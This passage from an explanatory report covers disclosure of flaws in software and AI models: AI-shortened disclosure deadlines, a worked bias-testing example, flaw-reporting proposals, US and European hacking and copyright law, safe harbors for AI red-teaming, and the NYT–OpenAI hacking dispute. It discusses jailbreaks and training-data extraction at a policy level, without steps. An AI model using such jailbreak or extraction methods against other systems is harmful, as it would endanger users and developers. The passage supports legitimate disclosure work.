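Lbath and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1,417 Zero Day Initiative advisories. For the flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, just under the 120-day limit. The repairs may take that long, or vendors may be working to the deadline. If vendors are working to the deadline, a shorter one should produce faster repairs, at least from those with engineers to spare.

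### AI-found bugs and the 90-day deadline

In November 2026, two of the organisations that find the most bugs decided to try shorter disclosure deadlines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports that Project Zero now publishes a flaw's details 90 days after reporting it to the vendor, whether or not a fix exists, and will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Project Zero no longer allows an extra month for installing patches, so if a vendor releases a patch on day 83, the details now come out seven days later rather than thirty.

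Project Zero's reasons all concern language models. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team thinks models help attackers find the same bugs sooner and turn a patch into a working exploit almost immediately. In its view, withholding details for a month therefore gives users a false sense of secrecy. The team also finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, and can no longer negotiate over each one.

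Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* describes a similar change by Anthropic, whose Claude models find vulnerabilities in other people's software. From January 2027, Anthropic's disclosure deadline will be 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, but it will still usually wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The two organisations therefore disagree about whether waiting after a patch protects anyone.

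The two policies also disagree about whether a bug's severity should affect the deadline. Project Zero argues that severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a bug. That is probably right, but attackers who find a severe bug can do more damage. A severe bug is worse to leave secret and also worse to publish unfixed, so severity alone doesn't show whether either policy's deadline should be shorter or longer.

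OpenAI had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same trend. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left disclosure timelines "open-ended by default" because the company expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, and wanted maintainers to have time to repair them properly.

Some evidence suggests that flaws now stay secret for less time. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that security researcher Himanshu Anand disclosed a flaw to an online shop in April 2026 and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. In another case, a researcher and the distributors of Linux agreed to keep a flaw secret for five days, but other people found and published the same class of flaw within hours. Lbath and colleagues report that three parties reported one flaw in the programming language PHP within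 six weeks, and that attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended.

Suppose that, on average, one other person finds a given bug every six weeks, a much lower rate than in Anand's case. If these discoveries happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance that someone else finds the bug within 90 days is about 88%, compared with 1.4% on the older estimate. A 30-day deadline would lower the chance to about 51%, so the secret still wouldn't be safe. But Anand's shop and the Linux flaw made news because they were striking, and nobody knows how many bugs are as easy to find.

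The objection to shorter deadlines is that the people who fix the flaws have limited time. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities. Volunteers maintain many such projects. The researcher Marcus Hutchins warned, in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". Vendors also told Project Zero that a harsh deadline might push them to fix the bugs it reported before worse ones reported by others.

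How the finder sends reports may matter as much as the deadline. Lbath and colleagues calculate that maintainers had fixed 25% of the Anthropic reports that an outside security firm had reviewed first, but only 5% of those Anthropic sent directly. Outside maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of the reports from programmes that sent fewer and chose them carefully. The programmes also differed in other ways, including the severity and age of their findings, so careful selection may explain only part of the gap. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to suggest fixes where it can and to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch. This probably helps volunteer maintainers more than an extra month before disclosure would.

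Public records do not yet show the damage that the new deadlines are supposed to prevent. The number of recorded vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time vendors took to fix them or in the time between disclosure and attack. The median in the latest quarter of Zero Day Initiative data was 148 days, the highest in the series, but it came from only 28 cases. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may be coping so far, or that attackers may be using AI in ways the records miss. A shorter deadline is a reasonable precaution when the vendor is large and able to work faster, but it is much harder to justify when the maintainer works on the software at weekends.

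### Why a flaw in a model is different

All these rules assume people can agree on whether a flaw exists and when it has gone. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee explain in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) why this is harder with AI models. A programmer can often repair a software bug by changing a few lines of code. To repair a model, its developer may have to retrain it, alter its design or change its intended use. Most people use models over the internet, where the developer can change the model without telling anyone, so a reporter may be unable to reproduce earlier behaviour or check that a repair worked.

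Models also make mistakes in normal use. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that lets one unwanted email through, which is hardly worth reporting. A reliable way to get any email past the filter is worth reporting, and so are some failures that should never happen even once. For everything in between, the reporter has to show how often the failure occurs, and somebody has to decide what rate is unacceptable.

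Suppose Ewa, who works for a tenants' charity, asks three companies' chatbots how large a deposit a landlord should demand from an applicant. She gives each chatbot 200 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's surname, which is English in one and Polish in the other. The first company's chatbot suggests a higher deposit for the applicant with the Polish surname in 60 pairs, a lower one in 20 and the same in the rest. The second company's chatbot suggests a higher deposit for that applicant in 34 pairs and a lower one in 22, and the third's does so in 45 and 20.

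If surnames made no difference, the unequal pairs would split about evenly. Chance would almost never produce a split as lopsided as 60 to 20. It would produce one as lopsided as 45 to 20 about three times in a thousand, and one as lopsided as 34 to 22 about one time in seven. Ewa therefore has strong evidence against the first and third companies' models and weak evidence against the second's. A screenshot of a single pair would have proved nothing, because every model sometimes favoured the Polish applicant.

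### The biased answer under the software rules

Ewa wants to do this properly, so she starts with coordinated disclosure, but first she has to work out whom to write to. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Some accepted only security vulnerabilities, and OpenAI had one form for those and another for harmful content. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Ewa needs to fill in at least three forms, and she has found little to suggest that one company would pass her report to the others.

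The first company's security team replies that this isn't a vulnerability. The team is right under the definition that Cattell and colleagues quote from the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, because nobody has broken into anything, altered data or shut down a service. When a vendor gives Project Zero an answer like that, Project Zero publishes the report. Ewa could publish today too, but readers would very likely try her questions on the other two models, whose developers are still investigating.

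So she gives all three companies 90 days. On day 40 the first company updates its model. She runs her test again and gets 41 to 30, a split that chance would produce about one time in four. A deadline can't settle whether the update counts as a fix, because the bias may have disappeared, shrunk, or survived in questions she didn't ask. The company could also have trained the model on her 200 pairs, which would improve her results without helping a tenant called Nowak who wants to rent a garage.

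Waiting is also hard to justify in Ewa's case. While the baby monitor researcher keeps quiet, most voyeurs don't know how to exploit the flaw. Ewa's silence offers no such protection, because the flaw in her case does harm without an attacker. Landlords follow the advice in good faith, and some tenants pay more every day that she waits. If she published, landlords could ignore the advice and tenants could challenge it.

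She still has a good reason to write to the companies first, because she might be wrong. Cattell and colleagues worry that a report based on a skewed sample could damage public trust in a system that works. But a company needs a few weeks at most to check for a skewed sample, and the argument for waiting 90 days is based on the time needed to write and test a patch.

### A flaw report and a coordination centre

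*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors, proposes a system for reports like Ewa's. As Longpre and Appel summarise it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a researcher would fill in one standard AI Flaw Report and send it to a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass it to everyone who might need to act. The paper also recommends that developers promise legal protection to researchers who follow the rules.

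In her report, Ewa would name the three models, say when she tested them, explain how to repeat the test, and identify the policies she thinks the answers violate. She would add tags to help the recipients decide what to handle first. Because the flaw concerns a model's outputs, she would also state how often the unwanted answers appeared. The three splits from her test would show this well and stop a journalist from treating the three companies as equally at fault.

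The centre would then send the report to all three developers. It could also reach companies that Ewa has never heard of, such as a lettings website whose chatbot runs on the first company's model. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that recipients subscribe to tags. Meta might follow reports about one of its Llama models, and a housing regulator could ask for everything tagged as discrimination.

This would solve Ewa's problem of whom to tell, since many flaws transfer between similar models and she can't be expected to know every product that contains one. It would help less with deciding when to tell them. Longpre and Appel note that when a flaw transfers, reporting it before it is fixed can be riskier. If the centre sends a dangerous jailbreak to ten companies, one careless employee could leak it, and the slowest company may hold up publication for everyone. Routing the report through the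 centre also wouldn't settle whether the deposits are unfair. The second company could promptly receive a well-prepared report and still reply that nothing is wrong.

Part of the proposal now exists. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and built FLARE-AI, an online form with six required questions that produces a machine-readable report. The reporter can keep the report or have it sent to developers, security agencies and public databases of her choice. The system doesn't store reports, so thieves can't steal them all from one place. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found and pointed out confusing terms. Longpre and colleagues leave to later research whether the form leads to more reports or quicker action.

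### Who decides whether it is a flaw

Cattell and colleagues had already proposed a way to handle a denial like the second company's. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour that falls outside the model's purpose and limits, as stated by its developer in a document called a model card. If the first company promises in its model card that the model's advice is free of demographic bias, Ewa can hold the company to it. Under their proposal, when a company rejects a report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel. If the second company said that its records showed no bias, the panel could inspect them in private, which Ewa could not do.

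This only holds the company to its own promises, so a careful company could promise very little. Suppose the third company's card describes the model as unfinished material for other developers and makes no claim about fairness. The same deposits would then be a flaw in the first company's model but not in the third's. Cattell and colleagues would partly fix this by counting a purpose as within the card's scope once enough people use the model for it, whether or not the developer had planned for it. If thousands of landlords were asking about deposits, the third company couldn't say that its model was never meant for them. Someone would still have to decide how many users are enough and persuade companies to accept a panel that can overrule them. Cattell and colleagues arranged to try the process, including the panel, at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2024.

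Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, needs no such agreement because it binds only Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Under the policy, Transluce generally reports a security vulnerability to the developer first and publishes within 60 days. For behavioural flaws, it decides case by case whether to warn the developer, based on whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to apply it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public.

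Ewa's finding would count as behavioural. It has no specific fix, and publishing it would help people choose a better chatbot without giving criminals anything useful, so under Transluce's policy she could reasonably publish at once. This result is sensible, and it follows from considering whom secrecy would protect. The drawback is that developers can't predict what Transluce will do, and have to trust an organisation that gets attention when it publishes. Transluce may also withhold advance notice from companies that retaliate against researchers or don't offer them safe harbor.

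The two categories fit universal jailbreaks less neatly. Transluce lists them among security vulnerabilities, but its definition of a security vulnerability also requires that a specific technical fix "exists and is feasible to implement". A universal jailbreak may have no such fix, and nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded. If such a jailbreak helped with making biological weapons, publishing it on day 60 would be reckless, however slow the developers had been. The policy therefore lets Transluce withhold details likely to do more harm than good. This means the deadline may not apply to the most dangerous flaws, and Transluce gives up the threat of publication that pushes developers to act. It could still announce that the jailbreak exists and which models it affects, much as Project Zero did in its 2025 trial, which would embarrass the developers without giving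 anyone the jailbreak.

### What universities and conferences require

Academic researchers have further rules to follow. If Ewa worked at a university, she might first ask its ethics committee, whose main purpose is to protect research participants. Because she questioned chatbots, not people, the committee might decide it had nothing to review. Cattell and colleagues reasoned the same way about their own paper.

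The *Menlo Report*, published by the US Department of Homeland Security in 2012, asks computer researchers to consider people outside their studies. It takes three principles from medical and behavioural research: respect for persons, beneficence (weighing likely harms against benefits) and justice in who bears the risks. It adds a fourth, respect for law and the public interest. The report was a response to studies of networks and malicious software, which can harm thousands of people who never agreed to take part and don't know about the research. Under these principles, the owners of the baby monitors matter even if the researcher tested only her own, and Polish tenants matter even though none of them wrote to Ewa's chatbots.

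Conferences can enforce such principles because researchers need their papers accepted. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference in the field, has told authors who find a vulnerability to explain what they have done to protect the people it affects. Its calls for papers have said that telling vendors 45 to 90 days before publication will normally satisfy this. Some AI researchers already work this way. Cattell and colleagues describe a team that found a way to make ChatGPT repeat parts of its training data, told OpenAI privately and published only after 90 days.

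That team had good reason to wait, since anyone who learned the method could have used it to extract people's personal details. If Ewa submitted her results to the same conference, she could follow the usual rule by keeping quiet for 45 days, but she might protect tenants better by telling them right away.

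## Permission and good faith in law and contract

Most security researchers would forgive the student for typing the second number, because she meant no harm and was careful, but a court might not. Hacking laws mostly protect a system owner's right to refuse access, and legislators and prosecutors have only recently begun to give weight to a researcher's intentions.

### Permission in the US hacking statute

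Federal prosecutors in the United States charge hackers mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which dates from the 1980s. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to exceed authorized access, and thereby obtain information from a "protected computer". That term covers any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, which includes almost anything connected to the internet.

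The offence requires no damage, so the intruder who read a company's files and then wrote to the manager had, on the face of it, committed a crime as soon as he obtained the information. He could face up to a year in prison for a first offence, or up to five years if he did it for private financial gain. The statute exempts authorized police and intelligence work but has no exemption for research.

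The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act doesn't define "without authorization", but it defines exceeding authorized access as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". Courts disagreed for years about whether people exceeded authorized access if they had permission to open a file but opened it for a forbidden reason.

The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (No. 19-783, 2021) that a person who is allowed to look up information on a computer doesn't exceed their access by doing so for an improper reason. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. Justice Barrett, writing for a majority of six, reasoned that the gates to each part of a computer are either up or down, meaning that a person either can or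 can't access it. Van Buren could access the database, so his corrupt reason didn't matter. Justice Thomas, in a dissent that two others joined, compared him to a valet, who may park a car but may not take it for a joyride.

*Van Buren* protects people who break rules about how to use a system they are already allowed to enter. Since the ruling means that a bad motive doesn't make permitted access a crime, a good motive presumably doesn't excuse forbidden access, so the ruling doesn't help a researcher who enters a system without authorization in order to warn its owner.

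In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers can close a gate or whether contracts and policies can too. The student's university website would show any record to any logged-in student, but its terms allowed her to view only her own. Whether the gate was closed to her therefore depends on whether those terms count.

### The Justice Department's definition of good faith

In May 2022, a year after *Van Buren*, the Department of Justice issued a *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy for federal prosecutors. Under it, they may charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas, and not if a contract alone does. Embellishing a dating profile against the site's terms, for example, may break a contract, but the department won't treat it as hacking.

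The policy also told prosecutors they should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant intended and carried out "good-faith security research". The department took its definition of the term from a 2021 recommendation by the Register of Copyrights, who had written it for people who break digital locks on software. The definition has three conditions, each resembling a custom among security researchers.

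The person must access the computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw. The definition is partly circular, since it uses "good-faith" to explain good faith, but "solely" excludes an intruder who finds a flaw and then stays to read the files. The student probably meets this condition if she typed the second number only to see whether the fault was real, but not if she also wanted to know a rival's marks. Under a very strict reading, "solely" would exclude anyone who hoped the discovery might lead to a job. A sensible prosecutor would distinguish a person's reason for entering a computer from her reasons for taking up security research, although the policy doesn't explicitly make this distinction.

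She must also work in a manner "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". Because "designed" refers to her planning, a careful tester who crashes a server through bad luck can still qualify, while a reckless one who breaks nothing may not. Avoiding "any harm" is demanding, though, because even looking at a stranger's address invades his privacy a little. The student would have had a stronger case if she had asked a classmate for permission to try his number.

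Finally, the information must be used "primarily" to promote the security or safety of that class of devices or services, or of the people who use them. This is looser than "solely", so a researcher can still publish a paper under her own name or earn something from her work. The definition doesn't require her to tell the vendor first, so even full disclosure could qualify if she published to protect users. Releasing a working exploit, however, might fail the condition about harm. The department's example of bad faith is someone who looks for security holes to extort the owners.

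None of the conditions requires the owner's permission. Researchers who have permission, for example under the rules of a bug bounty, aren't accessing anything without authorization and have little need for the policy. It matters mainly to people who enter systems without permission, and for them the department came close to adopting the researchers' own view that purpose and care can excuse the lack of permission. Spafford might well have objected, since he thought entering without permission was wrong regardless of what the person did afterward.

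The student's case shows how much is left to judgement. The department says it may still charge, for example, someone who has permission to use only their own account on a shared service but opens another person's. This is very close to what she did. Her lawyer could answer that the website never separated one student's page from another's. The prosecutor could reply that a technical barrier doesn't have to succeed, and that requiring a login was at least an attempt at one. If she lost that argument, she would need evidence of good faith, which she would have if she had followed the researcher's advice to open as few records as possible, keep no copies and write to the university promptly.

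### Prosecutors, states and private lawsuits

When the Department of Justice announced its revised charging policy for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said the department had "never been interested in prosecuting good-faith computer security research as a crime". If so, the policy may have changed few outcomes, and Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* says it is unclear how much the policy changed the department's approach. The policy did add a check on individual prosecutors, who must consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the statute and inform the Deputy Attorney General if they want to proceed against that section's advice.

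The Justice Department's policy is only an instruction to its own lawyers. Under its last paragraph, it creates no right enforceable in court. A defendant who thinks a prosecutor has ignored it can complain to the department, but she can't ask a judge to dismiss the charge for that reason. The department can also rewrite the policy without going to Congress. States have their own computer crime laws, and their prosecutors don't answer to the department.

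The policy also does not stop a company from suing. The U.S. Code lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue within two years, if the conduct involved one of several listed harms. A loss of at least $5,000 within a year is the easiest of these to show, because "loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to the intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring the system.

The manager who received the intruder's honest letter might follow CERT's advice for a site in his position, which was to reload the software and change every password. Hiring a consultant for a week to do this could easily cost more than $5,000. The intruder may have altered nothing and wanted only to help, but his report gives the company both the evidence and the expense it needs to sue him. A company that sued him would look ungrateful, and other researchers might stop reporting flaws to it, but a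 researcher with no lawyer and no savings may not want to depend on a company's concern for its reputation.

### The copyright exemption and the AI petition

The department borrowed its definition of security research from the Register of Copyrights, who had defined the term because copyright law created a separate problem for researchers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A researcher who buys a baby monitor and breaks the encryption on its software to look for flaws could violate the section without accessing anyone else's computer.

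Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the Register's recommendation. Security researchers won a broad one in 2015 and have kept it since. It covers good-faith research on lawfully acquired devices, or on computers whose owner or operator agrees.

In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a similar exemption for research into bias in generative AI models. Supporters feared that the existing exemption covered only security, so they widened the request to "trustworthiness" research, which would also cover discriminatory, sexual or infringing output. They included HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations; the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security research; and a group of academics. The computer crime section of the Justice Department and Senator Mark Warner also wrote to stress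 the value of such research.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) records replies from three sets of opponents. An association of app developers thought the exemption would have no real limits. The bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs worried that it would cover disc players, since manufacturers were putting AI into them. A group representing creators argued that the researchers hadn't identified any digital lock they needed to break, and that the real obstacle was terms of use.

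The Register, Shira Perlmutter, agreed with the last of these objections and recommended against the exemption. The supporters' evidence concerned models such as ChatGPT, which run on a company's computers and which people use over the internet. Even without section 1201, the company could decide who has an account, limit how many questions they ask, and close the account of anyone who breaks its rules. Perlmutter also doubted that the research violated the section. The Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, told reporters that the decision was not a judgement on the policy behind the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). She said the issue was outside the section's scope and suggested that Congress or other agencies might act.

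The supporters had argued that legal risk worsened researchers' fear of losing their accounts. In an August letter, the Hacking Policy Council (2024) and the academics pointed to the many people who had signed an open letter asking for protection. The signatures are good evidence that researchers were worried, but they don't show that section 1201 was the cause. Perlmutter's reasoning on that point is persuasive, because an exemption from copyright law won't reopen the account of a tester whom a company has banned for asking forbidden questions.

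Perlmutter was less convincing when she wrote that an exemption "is not necessary to allow this socially important research". It may be unnecessary as far as copyright is concerned, but her own findings show that companies' terms restrict the research. One study in the record noted that independent testers concentrated on Meta's models because they could download them and had no account to lose. She cited this as a sign that section 1201 wasn't hindering work on open models, but it also suggests that the threat of a ban affects which models outsiders examine.

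The decision did give researchers some comfort, since the office in charge of the exemptions thinks they probably aren't breaking the law. A court could disagree, though. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported that the office's recommendation differed from that of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which it has to consult.

The U.S. Copyright Office announced in *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (28 October 2026) that the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which will get a full review. Renewal would keep the security research exemption in force until October 2030. The Office has sorted the proposals for new or wider exemptions into ten classes and set deadlines of 7 December 2026 for supporters' evidence, 22 February 2027 for opponents'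 evidence and 22 March 2027 for replies. Perlmutter had invited AI researchers to try again if they could show that section 1201 itself was hindering their work.

### Portugal, Belgium and Britain

Some countries protect researchers in the criminal law itself, which courts must apply. Portugal did so in December 2025 with Decree-Law 125/2025, which added an article to its cybercrime law that exempts certain acts from punishment because they serve the public interest in cybersecurity. The researcher must aim only to find vulnerabilities she didn't create and to improve security by disclosing them. She must immediately report what she finds to both the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre. She may do no more than the search requires, and she has ten days after the vulnerability is fixed to delete any data she obtained.

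The Portuguese law is stronger than the American policy because a defendant can rely on it in court. It is also stricter, since it rules out particular methods, including phishing and attacks that overload a service, whereas the Justice Department asks more generally whether the work was designed to avoid harm. The Portuguese law also doesn't protect people who seek an economic benefit from the discovery beyond their normal professional pay. Under the American policy, a researcher who also hoped to profit a little can still try to show that she used her findings "primarily" for security.

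Belgium has protected uninvited researchers since 2023 on similar conditions, but it also requires them to get the national cybersecurity centre's agreement before making a vulnerability public. This takes the decision about timing away from both the researcher and the vendor, who have argued about it since the days of Bugtraq. A slow or timid agency could keep a flaw secret for a long time, and a researcher who published without its agreement would risk prosecution.

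Britain has moved more slowly. Its Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly gain unauthorised access, even if the intruder damages nothing, and provides no defence for research. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for people who find and share vulnerabilities, if they follow certain safeguards. Until Parliament enacts one, a British student who types the second number must rely on the university not calling the police, or on prosecutors deciding that charging her is not in the public interest.

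If the student lived in Lisbon, her lawyer could give her a much clearer answer: report the flaw today to the university and the national centre, and don't ask for money. But these laws and plans deal with vulnerabilities in computer systems, so they offer little to someone like Ewa, who tested three chatbots for bias against tenants with Polish surnames and didn't break into anything.

### Testing for bias and losing the account

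Ewa doesn't seem to need a defence. She opened accounts, asked questions and read the answers. Even if the companies' terms forbade her test, the Department of Justice won't prosecute someone solely for violating the terms of a web service that lets the public register without human review.

Ewa's position gets worse if a company notices her. She sent each chatbot 400 applications that differed only in a surname, which an automated filter could easily flag as abuse. Longpre and Appel point out that companies' terms may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that either term, if read broadly, could cover much ordinary research. The company can close her account immediately, without suing her or giving a reason. Ewa then can't check whether the model has improved, and if her charity uses the same account to write its letters, it loses access too.

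In early 2024 Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, and Reid Southen, a film concept artist, showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned Southen after he reported his first results. Supporters of an exemption from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act cited the pair's article, but no such exemption would have prevented the ban.

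Suppose the company also writes to Ewa, telling her clearly that she may no longer use its service, and she opens a new account to finish her test. The Justice Department treats people as unauthorized once they have received and understood such an unambiguous message, so her breach of contract might now also count as unauthorized access. The department's promise to security researchers might not protect her, because it covers the testing of "a security flaw or vulnerability", and the first company's security team has already told her that her finding isn't one. A security researcher who kept testing after such a letter could at least argue that she had acted in good faith under the policy, but Ewa might not be able to, even though she had caused no more harm.

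A prosecutor is very unlikely to bring that case, but it shows how awkwardly the word "security" divides AI research. The Copyright Office examined a study that tried jailbreaks on thirteen kinds of forbidden request, including malware, hate speech and financial advice. The researchers used much the same techniques for all of them and reported the results in much the same way. A tester can therefore go from security research to something else by changing the subject of her question, and she may not know which she has done until she reads the answer.

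### Safe harbors for AI research

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues proposed that AI developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a developer wouldn't sue people whose good-faith research followed its rules on disclosure and avoiding harm. Under a technical safe harbor, it wouldn't suspend their accounts for that research. Security researchers had long asked for protection from lawsuits. They had less need for protection from account suspensions, because someone who owns a baby monitor can keep testing it even if the manufacturer objects.

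Companies can fairly object to the promise about accounts, because someone who wants help with a weapon may type the same words as someone testing whether the model gives such help, and will readily claim to be testing. A filter that acts within seconds can't check anyone's intentions. Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues suggested that independent bodies, such as universities, could vet researchers beforehand, and that companies could offer a transparent appeal to anyone they had suspended. Vetting would help established researchers most, while someone like Ewa would benefit more from an appeal, where she could show the company her list of surnames, although she would have to stop work while she waited.

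HackerOne turned part of this into a standard text that companies can adopt. Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, reports that the company had earlier urged the Justice Department to explain how its policy applied to AI. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, told him that the department's wording had reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The department had given no further guidance when HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026.

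A company that adopts HackerOne's safe harbor for AI testing agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized. An authorized researcher isn't trespassing and doesn't have to rely on a prosecutor's discretion. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, the company also promises not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and to support the researcher if a third party makes a claim over authorized research.

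The promises cover only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. The travel company with the booking chatbot might adopt the framework while running its chatbot on a large AI developer's model. A tester who gets the chatbot to insult a customer would then have the travel company's permission. If the developer sees the insults in its records and objects, the travel company can speak up for the tester, but it can't waive the developer's right to enforce its own terms. The developer might cut off the travel company's access to the model, which would give the company a strong reason to discourage future testers.

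The framework is also voluntary, and HackerOne offers it to its own customers. The developers of the most important models have written their own rules. Anthropic's responsible disclosure policy, as Johnson describes it, protects people who test "for the sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability and who do only what is necessary to prove it exists. They must not tell the public or a third party about the vulnerability without "notice" from Anthropic. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. These terms are common in coordinated disclosure and reasonable for a leak of customers' data, but they fit Ewa's research poorly because she needed hundreds of answers to prove anything and may never have found a "vulnerability".

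### State AI laws that don't mention researchers

American state legislators could have required developers to protect such research, but they have mostly concentrated on preventing catastrophes. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, Disclose.io (2026), a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, examined ten bills on the most advanced AI models in seven states. By August, four of the ten had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. They place duties on large developers, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents. None of the ten creates an offence or a safe harbor for researchers.

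Disclose.io is concerned for researchers who use an AI model to test somebody else's system. A Michigan bill, for example, would require developers to plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", without distinguishing an attacker from a penetration tester with a signed contract. A developer with a legal duty to prevent cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse a request that looks like hacking, and little reason to check whether the user has permission.

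The California law and those modelled on it concern disasters, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Ordinary penetration tests fall far below that. Disclose.io accepts this reading of the text but argues that developers will restrict any capability that could in theory lead to such a disaster. This is plausible, but it is an inference, as Disclose.io acknowledges, and it would be hard to confirm. AI companies were already refusing requests for help with hacking before any of these bills existed, so a researcher who meets a refusal can't tell whether the law influenced it.

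Connecticut's law comes closest to security testers' idea of permission. It defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that impairs data or a system. An authorized test is therefore not a cyberattack, and the developer has no duty to plan for it as one. The developer can still refuse the tester. Disclose.io recommends the definition to other states but notes that a safe harbor would go further by forbidding developers to treat authorized tests as misuse.

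### Whether The New York Times hacked ChatGPT

The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in December 2023, raised the question of what counts as hacking. The complaint included many examples of OpenAI's models reproducing long passages from Times articles almost word for word. In a February 2024 motion to dismiss parts of the case, OpenAI alleged that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products".

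According to OpenAI, that person needed tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug that the company was working to fix, and used deceptive prompts that broke its terms. The prompts also contained parts of the articles that the Times wanted the model to reproduce. OpenAI argued that ordinary people don't use ChatGPT this way, so the examples showed little about what its customers received. A month earlier, OpenAI had complained that the Times mentioned seeing such copies but refused to share examples that the company could use to fix the problem.

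The Times answered that the accusation was "as irrelevant as it is false". Its lawyer, Ian Crosby, said the newspaper had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence that OpenAI had copied the newspaper's work. The Times couldn't inspect the training data before it sued, so prompting the model was one of its few ways to find out what the data contained.

OpenAI's accusation that the Times hacked its service was weak by the tests that American prosecutors use. The service was open to the public, and the Times, according to OpenAI, entered prompts that violated the terms. The Justice Department wouldn't charge anyone for that alone. OpenAI made the accusation while defending itself against a copyright claim, where calling the Times's testers hackers made their evidence look manufactured.

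The Times wasn't doing good-faith security research, because it used what it found primarily to try to win a lawsuit. It also ignored the customs of coordinated disclosure. The academics who got ChatGPT to repeat parts of its training data told OpenAI privately and gave it 90 days, whereas the Times published its examples in a court filing. Its reason was defensible, since a party that expects to sue has little interest in helping its opponent remove the evidence. A newspaper may look for proof of a legal wrong without being either a criminal or a security researcher, and the usual hat colours don't cover that case.

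OpenAI's better argument was that the examples were limited evidence of harm. If a model copies an article only after thousands of attempts by someone who already has part of the text, readers are unlikely to use it to avoid paying for a newspaper. That doesn't answer the separate complaint that OpenAI copied the articles to train the model.

In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed some claims but allowed the main copyright claims to continue, including the claim that OpenAI was liable for infringement by its users. The hacking accusation came up again when the Times and other publishers asked for records of ordinary people's conversations with ChatGPT, partly to rebut the charge that they had hacked the chatbot to manufacture evidence. OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy. In January 2026 Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations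 with identifying details removed. These could show whether people who weren't trying to trick the model had also received the articles.

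## Pay, scope and confidentiality in bug bounties

Many of the researchers in these legal disputes got into trouble because they had no permission. A company that runs a bug bounty gives permission in advance by publishing rules, and anyone who follows them may attack the listed systems and earn money for the flaws they find. In exchange, bug hunters accept the company's decisions about what counts as a flaw, how much to pay for it and when they may talk about it.

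### From the rules to the reward

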